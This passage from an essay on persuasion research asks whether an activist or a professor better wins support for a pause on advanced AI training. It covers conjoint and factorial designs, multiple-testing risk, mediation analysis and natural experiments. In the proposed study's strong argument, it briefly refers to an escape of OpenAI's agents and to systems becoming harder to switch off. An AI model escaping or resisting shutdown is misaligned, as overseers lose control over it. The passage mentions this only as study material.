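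This is an efficient way to screen ideas because every choice provides evidence about every feature. But listing "has been arrested" draws attention to the arrest, which people might have ignored in a news story. Random combinations can also be implausible, such as a retired general who has glued himself to an office door. And because people must choose one of two messages, a feature can score well without persuading anyone, as in the MaxDiff tests.

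Sorace and colleagues dealt with this last problem by combining the most popular features into one message and testing it on new people. Support for net zero policies was 52% among those who read it, compared with 42% in a control group. A campaign that used a conjoint experiment to choose its spokesperson would need a similar follow-up test.

### What to measure

A speaker's style could affect the five outcomes, from approval of the group to willingness to act, in different ways, so researchers need to measure each one separately. In a study by Argyle and colleagues, participants' views on immigration and education moved by about 2.5 to 4 points, but the effects on whether they respected people who disagreed with them were weaker and less consistent. Measuring more outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. With five independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 23%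 chance of at least one significant result even if the speaker makes no difference. Researchers should therefore name their main outcome in advance.

These measures can still miss people who would never have listened. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) notes that most persuasion studies force participants to see the message, whereas people outside a study can scroll past it. The source can affect whether they do. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Zakary Tormala in which people were more open to hearing an opposing view from an AI than from a person, partly because they thought an AI wasn't trying to persuade them. An activist's article could therefore do as well as a professor's among people who have to read it, even if most people would stop at the headline when given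 the choice.

### Finding out why

If the activist wins less support, researchers will want to know whether people identify with her less, distrust her or feel pressured by her. They can use mediation analysis to try to divide the effect among these explanations. Suppose the activist lowers support by 6 points and identification with the speaker by 10 points. Suppose also that, among people who saw the same speaker, each extra point of identification is associated with 0.4 points more support. The analysis multiplies 10 by 0.4 and attributes 4 of the 6 points to identification.

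The calculation assumes that identification causes the extra support. But people who distrust big companies might both identify with activists and favour a pause. If the true effect of each point of identification were 0.1, identification would explain only 1 of the 6 points. Researchers can adjust for distrust of companies if they measured it beforehand, but no test can show that they have measured every factor that matters. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it determined only which speaker people saw, not how much they identified with that speaker. The research on extreme protest and weaker identification has the same problem, as does Kim's research on reactance.

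A better test would try to directly change how much participants identify with the activist, for instance by telling some of them that she is a nurse from their own state. That detail could also make her seem more trustworthy, so the experiment would still need placebo questions. Researchers who use mediation analysis can calculate how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn their conclusion, which at least lets readers judge whether one that strong is likely.

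### Learning from real protests

Natural experiments use events that expose some people to a protest and not others for reasons unrelated to their opinions. If a pollster is interviewing people when activists unexpectedly block a road, those who answered the day before can serve as a comparison group. Rain might have kept people at home in some of the 50 places where Irreplaceable held its walkout, so researchers could also compare later opinion in wet and dry places that usually have similar October weather.

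These studies capture real crowds and real news coverage, which no survey can reproduce. Their weakness is that they assume nothing else differed, which is doubtful for the M25 protests because they overlapped with the COP27 summit. Rain might also affect people's answers directly, for instance by changing their mood. Fifty places is a small sample, and someone in a rainy city could still watch the walkout on television.

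Surveys like the one at Harvard, which had no control group, are weaker evidence. Even a perfect natural experiment would measure only the combined effect of the protesters, their tactics and their demand. It could show that a blockade lowered support for a pause, but not whether support fell because people disliked the protesters or because they were hearing about the pause for the first time and disagreed with it.

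### A study for AI risk messages

A factorial experiment could separate those explanations. Every message would demand the same legal pause on training AI systems more capable than today's until independent tests show that developers can control them. A pause is a more useful demand to test than safety standards because support for it could rise or fall, while standards are already so popular that few people remain to be persuaded.

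The experiment would vary three features:

- **Speaker:** a computer science professor, or an organiser whom police arrested for blocking an AI company's entrance.
- **Argument:** a strong case that describes the escape of OpenAI's agents, links to a public account of it and explains why a more capable system could be harder to switch off, or a weak one that relies on films and on how often technology has surprised people.
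- **Tone:** calm or alarmed, with the same stated level of danger.

The study would use eight versions of the message with a speaker and four without one, plus a control group that would read about something unrelated. Every version with a speaker would say that the speaker belongs to the same group and does not want to ban existing chatbots. A language model could produce several wordings of each version, and people on both sides of the debate would check them for accuracy and balance.

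Before the main study, the researchers would need to check that readers rate the strong argument above the weak one. They might not, since AI Impacts' participants rated a pointless argument about music production highly. A pretest in which about 200 people read unsigned messages would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. If the strong argument did no better than the weak one, the study could not show whether an activist messenger makes people stop weighing arguments.

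Participants would rate their support for the pause before and after reading, with the question mixed in among others on different policies. If the two ratings correlated at 0.75, detecting a 3-point interaction would require about 3,800 people instead of 8,720, or 480 for each of the eight versions. Including the unsigned versions and the control group, the study would need about 6,240 people.

Support for the pause would be the main outcome. The researchers would also ask what people thought of the speaker, how likely they thought a catastrophe was and where they ranked AI among other issues. To measure action, they could let participants message their representative and count how many did. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a factorial experiment registered in June 2026, also includes a choice about whether to take up training. A second survey a month later would show whether any penalty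 had faded, as it did in the experiment by Hovland and Weiss.

The control group would show whether the arguments changed opinions at all. Hou and colleagues included their "Doomsday" packet partly to confirm that a single reading session could do so. Here, if even the professor's strong argument had no more effect than an unrelated article, finding no difference between the speakers would be weak evidence that the speaker doesn't matter.

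| Result | Likely meaning | What campaigners could do |
|---|---|---|
| Both speakers win similar support, more than the control group | The speaker is not what puts people off | Look for problems in the argument or the demand |
| The activist wins less, but the strong argument helps both equally | People penalise her but still weigh her case | Improve the argument, and change the speaker if that is easy |
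| The strong argument helps only the professor | People ignore or distrust what the activist says | Change the speaker, or rely on evidence that people can check |
| People dislike the activist but support the pause equally | Her unpopularity does not cost the policy support | Worry about it only if the group needs recruits or allies |
| The activist does worse only when she sounds alarmed | The penalty depends on her tone | Ask activists to speak more calmly |
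| No message beats the control group, whoever signs it | The case did not persuade this audience | Change the case, since a new speaker is unlikely to rescue it |

If the two speakers scored the same, a margin of error of about one point would be small enough to rule out a large penalty for this activist. The result would not rule out a penalty for a real activist, because a written statement leaves out the person's voice, clothes and history. The filmed speeches would be the natural next step.

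The researchers could also measure rationalisation directly by asking everyone to name the message's biggest weakness. Suppose 20% of those who read the professor's strong argument call the evidence weak, compared with 30% of those who read the same argument from the activist. Because the evidence is identical, the difference in speaker must have caused the extra 10 percentage points of criticism, even if each critic sincerely believes the evidence was the problem. If many of the activist's readers instead complain about her arrest but support the pause as much as the professor's readers do, her image has not reduced support. Campaigners who blame it for their failure would then be making the same mistake as the students who blamed the power saw.
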